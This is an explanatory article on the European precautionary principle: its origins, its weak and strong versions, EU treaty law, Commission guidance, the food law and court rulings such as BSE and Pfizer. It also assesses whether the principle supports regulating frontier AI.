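# The European precautionary principle and the case for regulating frontier AI

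## What is the precautionary principle, and why is it applied to AI?

The precautionary principle holds that public authorities may act against a serious risk even when the science is uncertain, and on some readings that they must. Governments first developed it to deal with air pollution and toxic substances in the sea, and Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes it a basis of EU environmental policy. Some advocates of strict rules for the most capable AI systems now rest their case on it. It is fair to ask which version they mean, because no single definition is generally accepted. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites academic work that found at least 19 definitions.

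### From German air to the Rio Declaration

The principle began as the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means care taken in advance, so "foresight principle" would be an equally good translation. In October 1971 the West German federal government sent parliament an environment programme (Bundesregierung, 1971). The interior minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote in its introduction that environmental protection must do more than react to damage already done, and must use *Vorsorge* and planning to prevent damage from arising. The programme also applied the idea to future generations, for whose sake nobody should use up all of nature's capacity to absorb pollution.

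At this stage, as Cousy (1996) observes in *The Precautionary Principle*, the word was a rather vague political maxim. It meant something close to ordinary prevention. The federal act on air pollution and noise, which came into force on 1 April 1974, made precaution a binding aim in addition to protection against harmful effects, as the Bundesregierung (1978) later reported to parliament. In practice, operators of factories and power stations had to limit their emissions to what state-of-the-art technology allowed. Because the standard was based on what the equipment could achieve, officials could demand cuts without first proving that a particular plant was making anyone ill.

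Sweden has some claim to having adopted the principle first, although the German term is the one that spread. The OECD notes that under Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969, authorities could require protective measures or ban an activity without showing that it would do damage, as long as the risk was not too remote.

The precautionary principle has been worded in several ways, some much stricter than others. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces its first international recognition to the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, an analysis written for the European Parliament, quotes a milder declaration from 1987, in which the states around the North Sea accepted that they might have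 to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. Three years later the same group of governments promised to act on persistent and toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link", which, read literally, covers cases where evidence is absent as well as those where it is incomplete.

Most people now quote the wording of Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments may not treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective action when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage. States are to apply this approach widely, "according to their capabilities".

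Principle 15 applies only when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible, and the measures must be cost-effective. Those who want to wait can still object on other grounds. The principle does not call for a ban or settle who bears the burden of proof. The declaration is not a treaty, but the 1992 conventions on climate change and biological diversity adopted similar wording.

### Prevention and precaution, risk and uncertainty

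The EU treaties list precaution and prevention side by side, so the two must mean different things. Prevention deals with dangers whose effects and probabilities are known. A speed limit outside a school is prevention, because higher speeds are known to kill more pedestrians. Precaution deals with dangers that people have reason to suspect but cannot yet establish. German lawyers drew this contrast between *Gefahr*, a danger likely enough to call for defence, and *Gefahrenverdacht*, the suspicion of a danger.

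This rests on a distinction that economists usually credit to Frank Knight, who wrote in the 1920s. Under **risk**, someone can calculate the probability of the bad outcome. Insurers don't know whose house will burn, for example, but they know roughly how many will, so they can set a premium. Under **uncertainty**, nobody can calculate the probability, because the knowledge of causes, effects or scale is missing. Someone standing at the edge of a frozen pond with no idea how thick the ice is faces uncertainty. Cousy cites the economist Christian Gollier's view that prevention deals with risk and precaution deals with uncertainty.

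On this view, a small probability is not by itself a reason for precaution. A one-in-a-million chance that engineers can calculate is a small risk and falls under prevention. The German writers drew the boundary more loosely and also counted remote and improbable dangers as grounds for precaution. The boundary is blurred in practice, because science always leaves some doubt, as the European Commission has conceded, and a danger can move from one category to the other as research proceeds. Gollier and Nicolas Treich therefore describe precaution as a way of managing the wait for better information, which makes any precautionary measure look provisional.

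### Weak and strong versions

The **weak version** of the principle is that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. A family follows it when they install a smoke detector without evidence that their house will catch fire, because the detector is cheap and a fire would be terrible. Principle 15 is the standard legal example. Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, thinks no reasonable person could object to this version. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people demand certainty before they will pay for precautions. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem.

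The **strong version** forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. In regulation, this reverses the burden of proof, so the producer must show that a product is safe, rather than the authority having to show that it is dangerous. The usual reference is the Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in Wisconsin in January 1998. In the text reproduced by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof, not the public. The statement also drops Rio's threshold of seriousness, so any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to call for precaution.

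How strict such a rule is depends on what the producer has to prove. To show that a product carries no appreciable risk is hard; to show that it will never do damage may be impossible. There is also a good deal of ground between the extremes. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein adopts, distinguished four rules:

- *Nonpreclusion:* uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation.
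- *Margin of safety:* regulators hold an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- *Best available technology:* operators must use the best technology there is, unless they can show that their activity poses no appreciable risk.
- *Prohibition:* regulators ban the activity, unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

The German emission limits of the 1970s come closest to the best-available-technology rule. So even while factories stayed open, the principle already required more in Germany, where it originated, than it does in the Rio Declaration.

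According to Bourguignon, most experts do not think the principle in itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version because it pressures firms to research the dangers of what they sell. Sunstein thinks the strong version is self-defeating, since strict regulation creates dangers of its own and a rule against creating any danger would therefore forbid the regulation too.

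### Frontier AI and the EU's rules

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software or answering questions about chemistry. **Frontier AI** means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A model can drop out of this category within a year as more capable models are released.

In EU law, **systemic risk** means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which differs from the term's meaning in banking. A model that enabled thousands of people to attack power grids could qualify, but a chatbot that misinforms one customer about a refund would not. **Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The term applies whether or not the system is conscious or hostile.

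The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sets providers' duties according to the level of risk. Providers of general-purpose models can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. One of the Code's recitals names the precautionary principle.

### The argument for applying it to AI

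A legal version of the argument comes from three professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They are concerned with human extinction, but the reasoning has a more general form:

1. Frontier AI could cause harm that is severe and irreversible. *(Disputed.)*
2. Science cannot yet establish how likely or how large that harm is. *(Widely accepted.)*
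3. If authorities wait for proof, they may act too late. *(Disputed.)*
4. So uncertainty must not delay protection. *(Hard to reject in the weak version, disputed in the strong one.)*

Much of the dispute about severe harm is over how likely a harm must be before we say it "could" happen. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens human existence, and rely on general agreement that the risk is not zero. That is a very low bar, since hardly any activity has zero risk, and critics have long complained that on such terms the principle would apply to everything. The OECD accordingly excludes imaginary and merely hypothetical dangers, and expects a scientific examination before the principle is applied. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, doubts that the knowledge about AI meets the threshold. However, the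 premise does not require extinction, so someone who finds that prospect fanciful still has to consider lesser catastrophes that would be irreversible.

Both sides largely agree that science cannot quantify the danger. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such answers record informed opinion, not the kind of frequencies an insurer uses, so the danger remains a case of uncertainty in Knight's sense. The lack of a figure does not favour either side. Advocates of regulation argue that governments designed the principle for this situation, while sceptics argue that nobody has yet shown the danger to exist.

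Whether waiting would be fatal depends on how the harm would arrive. If it built up slowly, legislators could learn from smaller accidents and tighten the rules. Many opponents of precaution assume something like this in every field. Bourguignon lists among their premises that acting when hazards arise is the most cost-effective course. But if AI systems began improving themselves very fast, in the "intelligence explosion" that Druzin and colleagues discuss, the first clear proof of harm might arrive together with the damage. The premise that waiting would be fatal is therefore a forecast about the technology, and it does not follow from the precautionary principle.

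The conclusion also depends on the principle applying to AI, a premise the list omits. Principle 15 is about the environment. EU courts have extended precaution to human health, but the OECD describes its use outside environmental policy as contested. Druzin and colleagues argue that it has grown into a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk to humanity. However, Bourguignon reports that its status as a general principle of international law is disputed.

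"Protection" can mean anything from a duty to test a model and report the results to a ban on training it. The weak version of the principle supports testing and reporting fairly easily, but it justifies a ban only with further argument about the drawbacks, including the medical and scientific benefits that people would forgo.

### May, must and should

People who invoke the principle for AI often do not distinguish between whether the EU is allowed to act, whether it is required to, and whether it would be wise to.

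Whether regulators *may* act is a question about legal power. It concerns whether an AI rule survives if a company challenges it on the ground that nobody has proved the danger. The weak version of the principle exists to defeat that objection.

Saying that governments *must* regulate AI implies a duty, which removing one excuse for inaction does not create. Druzin and colleagues recognize this gap and try to close it with human rights law. They argue that the right to life places states under a positive obligation to regulate AI against the possibility of extinction.

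Whether acting would be *wise* is a policy question, and the answer can differ from one measure to the next. A rule could survive every legal challenge and still be very expensive without reducing the danger. A government might also sensibly adopt a safeguard that no court would ever order.

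## What do the EU treaties and the Commission's guidance require?

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the basis for precaution in environmental policy, but it does not define the principle. Its second paragraph lists precaution with three other principles: that the Union should take preventive action, that it should deal with damage at its source as a priority, and that the polluter should pay (European Union, 2012). The drafters briefly stated what those three require but only named precaution, so the treaty alone does not show whether they meant something as mild as the Rio Declaration or as strict as the Wingspread Statement.

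Article 191(3) gives slightly more guidance. When the Union prepares its environmental policy, it must take account of the available scientific and technical data, of regional conditions and economic development, and of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action". Officials therefore have to consider the potential costs of waiting as well as those of a ban. But the duty to "take account" of costs is fairly loose, and nothing in the paragraph makes a measure unlawful because its costs exceed its benefits.

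### From the environment to health and the internal market

The treaty does not mention precaution anywhere else. Lawyers who want to apply it to food, medicines or consumer goods have to rely on other articles. Two of these are Articles 11 and 12, which the European Union (2020) lists among the treaty's provisions of general application. Article 11 makes environmental protection part of every Union policy, and Article 12 does much the same for consumer protection, but in weaker terms.

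Other treaty articles also call for a high level of protection. Article 168 obliges the European Union to ensure a high level of human health protection in everything it does. Article 169 commits the EU to protecting the health and safety of consumers, partly through internal-market laws. The EU adopts these laws under Article 114 to replace differing national rules with common ones, and the AI Act is partly such a law. When the Commission proposes an internal-market law that concerns health, safety, the environment or consumers, Article 114(3) requires it to start from a high level of protection and to take account of "any new development based on scientific facts".

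A high level of protection is not quite the same as precaution, because a legislator could want clean water and still insist on proof before restricting a chemical. Article 114 even requires evidence in one case. A member state that wants to introduce a stricter national rule after the EU has set a common one must produce "new scientific evidence" about the environment or the workplace, and must show that the problem is specific to that state. But Articles 114 and 191 also provide for safeguard clauses, which let member states take provisional measures under EU supervision. This is close to precaution in practice, although neither clause mentions uncertainty.

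In a resolution of December 2000, which Agence Europe's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 7860* reproduces in full, national ministers suggested examining whether to write the precautionary principle into the treaty's provisions on health and consumer protection too. Governments have revised the treaties since then, but the articles on these subjects, 168 and 169, still do not mention it.

### *Artegodan* and the general principle

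Judges closed the gap instead. The most explicit reasoning is in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), decided by the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). The case was about slimming pills that doctors in several countries had prescribed for years. In 1995 Germany raised the suspicion that they caused primary pulmonary hypertension, a lung disease that is usually fatal. The EU's committee of medicines experts at first kept the pills on the market with revised product information, although patients lost only 2 to 5 kg on average and regained the weight as soon as they stopped. In 1999 the committee found that the benefit no longer outweighed the risk. In March 2000 the Commission ordered the member states to withdraw the authorisations, and the manufacturers sued.

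The judges reasoned from the treaty articles of the time, which had different numbers but largely the same content. The treaty mentions precaution only under environmental policy, but the aims of that policy include protecting human health. The treaty also requires a high level of protection for health, consumers and the environment, and requires every other policy to take health and the environment into account. Because the institutions are responsible for these interests in all their work, the judges concluded that precaution applies beyond environmental policy. They called it "a general principle of Community law" that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment" and to put these interests ahead of economic ones.

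The judges qualified the word "requires" almost at once, though it is much stronger than anything in the Rio Declaration and an advocate of AI regulation might well cite it. They wrote that where science cannot determine whether a risk exists, recourse to the principle depends "as a general rule" on the level of protection that the authority has chosen at its own discretion. So the duty is mostly to meet a standard that the authority set for itself. The duty is stricter for an authorised medicine. The authority must suspend or withdraw the authorisation if new data raise serious doubts about the drug's safety or efficacy and those doubts make the balance of benefit and risk unfavourable.

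Despite the general principle, the court annulled the Commission's withdrawal decision. The General Court noted the annulment in *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2010), a later claim for damages by one of the manufacturers.

### What must happen before authorities invoke precaution

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the closest thing the EU has to instructions for applying the principle. Ministers had asked for it in April 1999, and the Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution to disguise protectionism. The Commission presented the document as general guidance that changes neither the treaties nor EU legislation, and said that it was not meant to be the last word. Its standing has since grown. Ministers endorsed its broad lines in their resolution of December 2000, and, according to Times Higher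 Education, the Court of First Instance largely reaffirmed its principles in *Pfizer* and *Alpharma*, two judgments on antibiotics in animal feed.

The European Commission's guidance depends on a distinction between risk assessment, the scientific evaluation of a danger, and risk management, the political decision on what to do about it. The Commission places precaution in risk management and warns against confusing it with the caution that scientists build into their work. For example, when toxicologists use animal tests to derive a safe daily dose for people, they apply a safety factor, which they make larger when the data are poor. The harder cases are those where the data are too thin for such a calculation and a cause is suspected but not demonstrated.

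Three things have to happen before authorities can invoke the principle. Take a herbal tea that shops already sell:

1. **Someone identifies a potentially harmful effect.** Doctors report liver damage in several people who drink the tea.
2. **Scientists evaluate it.** They try to find out which substance in the tea could be responsible, what it does to the liver and at what dose, how much of it people drink, and therefore how likely and how severe the harm is. Regulators call these four steps hazard identification, hazard characterisation, exposure assessment and risk characterisation.
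3. **Uncertainty remains.** The data are insufficient, inconclusive or too imprecise to determine the risk. Perhaps the patients also took a medicine that damages the liver.

The scientists have to attempt all four steps, but they do not have to complete them. Where possible, they should also write a report on how reliable their assessment is and what they still don't know. These requirements make it hard to justify a measure with a worrying story alone. The Commission adds that the principle can never justify an arbitrary decision.

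The guidance does allow the evaluation to have gaps. Officials should not justify inaction on the grounds that they have no proof of cause and effect, no measured relationship between dose and response, or no figure for the probability of harm. The European Commission also accepts that a risk assessment can rest on qualitative facts instead of numbers, citing a ruling on hormones in beef by the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Scientists do not have to agree, and officials should give due weight to a minority view if the people who hold it are recognised as credible and reputable. When data are inadequate, assuming the worst case can be prudent, although the Commission admits that combining several such assumptions exaggerates the real risk.

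Even if all three conditions hold, the authorities do not have to adopt a measure. The Commission calls the decision "eminently political", because it depends on how much risk a society is prepared to accept, and says that doing nothing can be a proper response. If the authorities do act, they can take milder precautionary measures than a ban, such as funding a study of the tea or telling the public about the suspicion.

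### Conditions on the measure

The European Commission expects any restriction the authorities adopt to meet six conditions. Five of them apply to risk management in general, and the Commission says they still apply when the science is uncertain. The sixth, about who produces the missing evidence, matters most when the evidence is incomplete.

The first condition is **proportionality**. In EU law, this generally means that a measure must be suitable, go no further than necessary and not impose burdens out of proportion to its aim. The Commission emphasises that the measure should fit the level of protection the authorities have chosen. They should not aim for zero risk, which hardly ever exists, and should look for less restrictive ways to reach the same level of protection, such as tighter controls, provisional limits or advice to people at particular risk. A total ban may be disproportionate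 in some cases but "the sole possible response" in others. Because the authorities choose the level of protection, this condition constrains them less than one might expect. For example, a government that accepts almost no risk of liver damage from tea can justify a ban fairly easily.

The Commission addresses delayed harm separately in its guidance. Some effects appear only ten or twenty years after exposure, or in a later generation, when it is too late to prevent the exposure. The Commission therefore wants authorities to take long-term effects into account when they judge whether rapid action is proportionate. This part of the guidance is the closest to the argument that waiting for proof could be fatal.

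**Non-discrimination** means treating comparable situations alike. A government that restricts the imported tea but not domestic products containing the same plant would need an objective reason.

**Consistency** means that a precautionary measure must be similar in nature and scope to measures already in force in equivalent areas where all the data are available. For the tea, regulators could look at how they treat a plant toxin that they understand well. The condition is less useful for a technology without close parallels, since people will disagree about which area is equivalent.

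**Examination of benefits and costs** covers both action and inaction, in the short and the long term. It should include an economic analysis where feasible, but must also consider how well each option would work and whether the public would accept it. Health carries more weight than economic considerations. The measure must also bring an overall advantage in reducing risk to an acceptable level. This partly answers Sunstein's complaint that strict regulation creates new dangers, because a ban that drove tea drinkers to something worse would fail the test. However, the Commission asks officials to compare the "most likely" consequences of acting and not acting. Taken literally, this would exclude an improbable catastrophe from the comparison, which is odd for a principle that deals with harms of unknown likelihood.

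**Review** keeps the measure provisional. Authorities should maintain it as long as the data are incomplete or inconclusive and they still consider the risk too high to impose on society, and should change or abolish it if new findings require. The time limit depends on scientific progress, not on a fixed date, so a provisional measure could last for decades if the research made no progress. The Commission therefore wants research to continue while the measure is in force. On food safety, where WTO rules apply, it adds that a shortage of money or a change in political priorities should not excuse excessive delay.

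**Responsibility for producing evidence** is the last condition. The authorities may assign the missing research to a particular party, such as the company that sells the product.

### Who has to prove what

The strong version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof for every activity, but EU law does so only for certain classes of product. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before anyone may sell them, and the European Commission describes this as one way of applying the principle. The legislator treats the substance as dangerous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. Until the risk to human health can be evaluated with sufficient certainty, the substance cannot lawfully be used, except for tests.

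Most products do not need prior approval, so consumers, campaign groups or public authorities may have to show what the danger is and how large it is. A precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer or importer, but the Commission rejects this as a general rule and wants authorities to decide case by case. It also wants to let companies fund the research voluntarily. The ministers took a similar position in the resolution that Agence Europe printed, though they put more emphasis on companies' responsibility for their own activities.

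In *Artegodan*, the Court of First Instance showed that the burden of proof can shift within a single approval system. A manufacturer that applies for authorisation must prove that its medicine works and is safe. Once it has the authorisation, which at that time lasted five years, the court presumes that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, and an authority that wants to withdraw it early must justify doing so. The authority needs "solid and convincing evidence" that may reasonably raise doubts about safety or efficacy, but it does not have to prove harm or resolve the scientific uncertainty. In principle the evidence must also be new, because otherwise the authority would only be changing its mind about facts it had already accepted.

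The manufacturers objected that acting on doubts amounts to reversing the burden of proof. The court rightly disagreed. A reversed burden would keep a drug off the market if nobody had studied it. To withdraw a drug, however, the authority must present evidence in court, so a lack of evidence favours the company. The rule is precautionary because evidence that raises doubts can be enough.

Reversing the burden of proof is normal in EU law, but it comes from legislation on a particular class of product. Invoking the precautionary principle is not enough by itself to extend the reversal to another product. Someone who wants that has to persuade the legislator to require prior approval, or justify a specific measure that shifts the burden.

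### The food regulation as a model

The Commission's guidance is not legislation, but its main ideas entered binding law two years later. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the EU's general food law, contains what the treaty lacks, a statement of when authorities may take precautions and how. It has four elements:

- **An assessment.** Authorities must first assess the available information.
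- **A possible harm and a remaining doubt.** The assessment must identify "the possibility of harmful effects on health" while scientific uncertainty persists.
- **A limited measure.** The authorities may then adopt provisional measures that are necessary for the EU's chosen level of health protection. These must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than that level requires, with regard to what is technically and economically feasible.
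- **A review.** The authorities must review the measures within a reasonable time, which depends on the nature of the risk and on the kind of information that would settle the doubt.

For the herbal tea, this could mean a temporary stop to sales while toxicologists test the plant. If the test takes six months, a review after five years would be hard to defend. If the suspected harm is a slow-growing cancer, a reasonable period before review would be much longer.

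Under Article 7, authorities "may" act but do not have to. Article 6 also stops short of a duty to act, but it requires those who manage food risks to take the precautionary principle into account where the conditions of Article 7 are relevant. They must also take account of the scientific assessment, which has to be independent, objective and transparent. Article 10 provides for a milder step, requiring authorities to take appropriate steps to inform the public, depending on how serious the risk is, where there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a food may be a risk to health.

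The design owes a good deal to trade law. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health already allowed provisional measures when the scientific evidence was insufficient. The European Commission lists four requirements that the WTO's appeal body drew from that agreement. A government may adopt such a measure only if the evidence is insufficient and the measure rests on the pertinent information available. It may keep the measure only if it seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Article 7 has close counterparts to most of these requirements, but it is written on the assumption that more information will arrive and imposes no express duty to seek it.

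EU legislators have since reused the model. For foods such as infant formula, Article 5 of Regulation 609/2013, headed *Precautionary principle*, applies Article 7 of the general food law by reference. This is convenient for food, where "hazard" means a biological, chemical or physical agent in something people eat. A legislator who wanted to copy Article 7 for another technology would have to decide what replaces the agent and the dose.

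### France's constitutional version

The French legislature has written a stricter duty for a narrower field. The Charter for the Environment, published on 2 March 2005 (Journal officiel de la République française, 2005), has constitutional rank, so it stands above ordinary French legislation. In the Constitutional Council's English version, *Charter for the Environment*, Article 5 applies when damage that science cannot yet predict "may seriously and irreversibly harm the environment". Public authorities "shall" then have the risk assessed and adopt temporary measures in proportion to it.

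Article 5 imposes a duty, whereas the EU's food law grants a power. But it sets a higher threshold than the Rio Declaration, because the damage must be both serious and irreversible, while either is enough under the Declaration. The damage must also be to the environment. The Charter gives everyone a right to an environment "which shows due respect for health", but the wording of Article 5 would exclude a dangerous medicine that doesn't damage the environment, as well as nearly all the harms that people fear from AI.

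Even this limited text met strong resistance. The economist Olivier Godard describes the dispute in *Le principe de précaution doit-il être interdit de Charte de l'environnement* ("Should the precautionary principle be kept out of the Environment Charter"). He says the strongest objections came from academic institutions and business organisations, which warned that Article 5 would block research and innovation and leave doctors, local politicians and company managers unsure of their legal position. The drafters kept the duty, and in Article 9 they also gave research and innovation a part in protecting the environment.

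### What the texts leave open

None of these documents specifies how much evidence is enough. Definitions of the principle differ mainly on this point, as Bourguignon observes, and the official EU texts also differ on it. The European Commission asks for "reasonable grounds for concern" after a preliminary scientific evaluation. Under the food law, the assessment need only identify a possibility of harm. The judges in *Artegodan* required solid and convincing evidence, perhaps because the medicines in question had already passed a safety review. All of the texts require some scientific evaluation first, but a cautious official and a less cautious one could still reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence and both comply with the texts.

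It is also unclear how far the principle reaches beyond the environment and health. The Commission called it a general principle that authorities should consider "in particular" in those fields, which suggests that there are others. But when it described what triggers the principle, it mentioned only risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. The Court of First Instance added safety to the list and applied the principle in all the Community's "spheres of activity".

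That phrase means that precaution can support a rule in any policy area, including the internal market, as long as the rule protects health, safety or the environment. An AI model that helped someone spread a dangerous virus would threaten human health, so the principle could cover a rule against that danger even though the rule concerned software. The argument is much weaker for a model that manipulated an election or emptied people's bank accounts. To cover those harms, a court would have to interpret "safety" more broadly than the dispute about slimming pills required.

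## How have the EU courts tested precautionary measures?

The treaties and the guidance do not specify how much evidence is enough to justify a precautionary measure, so judges have decided this case by case. Cases reach the EU courts when a company or government asks them to annul an EU measure, or when a national court refers a question of EU law that it needs answered to decide its own case. The General Court, called the Court of First Instance until 2009, hears most challenges by companies, and the Court of Justice sits above it.

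The Court of Justice gave cautious authorities wide discretion even before anyone argued about precaution by name. In *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*, Ferri (2025) describes a 1981 case in which the Court let the Netherlands ban an antibiotic used to preserve cheese, although research had not shown whether it was dangerous. In 1984 the Court accepted national limits on micro-organisms in milk products that might harm only particularly sensitive consumers.

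### Mad cow disease and the rule against waiting

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. Vets first detected it in the United Kingdom in 1986, and scientists suspected that it came from feed containing the remains of infected sheep. The British government banned such feed in 1988 and the riskiest offal a year later. On 20 March 1996 its independent scientific advisers reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link to BSE, but thought exposure to it before the offal ban was "the most likely explanation at present".

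Two days later the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. It recommended stricter handling of carcasses and feed, not an export ban. On 27 March the Commission nevertheless banned the United Kingdom from exporting live cattle, beef and many other cattle products anywhere in the world, pending a review.

The British government asked the Court of Justice to annul the ban. In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), it argued that existing safeguards had made any risk to people negligible, and that the Commission could have chosen a milder measure, such as tighter conditions on exports of beef from young animals. The judges upheld the ban in full. They held that when the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, the institutions may act without waiting "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully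 apparent". They never mentioned the precautionary principle, as Ferri points out, although they drew support from the treaty article on the environment. On the same day, the Court of Justice reached the same result in *National Farmers' Union*, a reference from the High Court in London.

The judges had other reasons besides uncertainty for upholding the ban. Inspectors had begun unannounced visits to British slaughterhouses in May 1995 and found a significant proportion breaking the rules, so safeguards that looked adequate on paper were failing in practice. There was also no system for tagging cattle and tracking their movements, so nobody could be sure a calf's mother was free of the disease. The ban was temporary, and the Commission had committed to further study. The judges could find the ban disproportionate only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", and they concluded that it was not,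 given the seriousness of the risk and the urgency.

The judges' reasoning is weakest on bull semen. The British government pointed out that the veterinary committee had already found no risk of transmission from it, and the Commission lifted that part of the ban after a new opinion. The judges upheld the semen ban for the earlier period because nobody had "definitively excluded" transmission from parent to offspring. Science rarely excludes a danger definitively, so if this reason were enough in general, an authority could ban almost anything.

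### *Pfizer* and the bar on hypothetical risk

The Court of First Instance dealt with that problem four years later in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), which is still the leading judgment on how much evidence a precautionary measure needs.

For many years farmers had mixed low doses of antibiotics into animal feed to make the animals grow faster on less food. One of these drugs, virginiamycin, belongs to the streptogramins, a class of antibiotics that doctors also use against dangerous infections. The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, and that the related human medicines would then stop working.

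Denmark banned the additive in January 1998. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle* (German Law Journal), notes that the Danish laboratory whose report led to the ban admitted that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which in July found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said that a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance came from livestock. About a week later Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, with further evidence that resistance could be transferred. The committee replied that the study added nothing new.

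The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed that December. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued and asked for the ban to be suspended until the case was decided. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health.

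Pfizer accepted that the institutions could take precautions against antibiotic resistance, but complained that they had acted for political reasons without enough science. It argued that the institutions had to show that the harm was probable, and that they had in effect demanded proof of zero risk. Pfizer said that no manufacturer could supply such proof for any chemical, and that a regulator that insisted on it would soon paralyse technical progress. The Council agreed that zero risk could not be the standard, but maintained that once new evidence pointed to a danger, the producer had to be able to show that the product was still safe.

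#### What counts as a risk

The judges first distinguished hazard from risk. A hazard is any product or process that could harm human health, while risk depends on how likely the product's use is to cause that harm. Virginiamycin was therefore a hazard if it could cause resistance in people at all, but the institutions also needed some scientific basis for thinking this might happen in practice.

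From this the judges derived the test that lawyers have quoted ever since. A precautionary measure may not rest on a purely **hypothetical risk**, meaning one "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The authority does not have to prove the risk, but the data available when it acts must adequately support the risk's existence. The judges cited an earlier ruling by the EFTA Court, which interprets the parallel market rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. As Ferri recounts, that court had found against a Norwegian ban on cornflakes fortified with iron and vitamins.

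The judges agreed with Pfizer that the institutions may not aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove scientifically that an antibiotic in feed carries no present or future risk. They added that a zero-risk standard was especially unsuitable here because the additive had gone through prior authorisation, which is itself a form of precaution.

There is some tension in treating risk as a matter of probability while reserving precaution for dangers whose probability nobody can calculate, since it is hard to see how an authority could ever assess such a risk. The judges asked for scientific support instead of a numerical probability. An authority that cannot complete a full assessment may still act, "at very short notice if necessary", when it considers a measure essential. The judges reasoned that the principle would have no content if authorities always had to complete a full assessment first.

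#### What the institutions have to show

Like the Commission's guidance, the court left it to politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable. They may consider how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm would be, whether it might appear late, and how concrete the suspicion is. They must aim for a high level of health protection, but it need not be the highest technically possible.

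The scientific assessment must come before any measure and be as thorough as the circumstances allow. The scientists' advice must be excellent, independent and transparent. If a company sues, the institutions have to show that they obtained such an assessment and that it gave them enough scientific information to conclude objectively that the product posed a risk. They do not have to show that the harm is real or how serious it would be.

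The Council had obtained an assessment but departed from the committee's conclusion, which Pfizer argued it could not do. The judges disagreed because the committee's role was advisory and its members had neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. However, as Segnana explains, an institution that rejects a scientific opinion must give specific reasons, at a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question". The Council met this requirement partly by using the committee's own analysis to reach a different conclusion.

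The committee's brief reply on the rat study gave no reasons, so the judges refused to treat it as a scientific opinion. They also rejected the Council's claim that a standing committee of national representatives had assessed the study, because that body was not independent and did not publish its analysis. They still let the Council rely on the study, holding that the circumstances were exceptional because the institutions already knew enough from the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments to understand it.

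#### Why the ban survived

Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics would be available if streptogramins failed, and that resistant bacteria made only people with weak immune systems ill. The judges rejected these arguments, replying that doctors had observed antibiotic resistance worldwide and that it was "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". They held that the Council was entitled to keep as many antibiotics as possible in reserve and to protect patients who needed particular care.

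In a matter this complex, the judges would intervene only if the institutions had made a **manifest error of assessment**, misused their powers or clearly exceeded the limits of their discretion. A manifest error is a plain mistake, not a conclusion that another expert would dispute, so the judges did not decide which scientists were right. Because this standard leaves so much to the institutions, the judges put more weight on procedure, especially the duty to examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially.

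Segnana thinks the court was right to leave the final choice to politicians. Ferri reports opposing criticisms from other scholars. Some complained that the judges went so far into the technical material that they behaved like a "super-expert". Others thought the court had treated the absence of full safety as uncertainty, which meant the principle could apply to almost anything.

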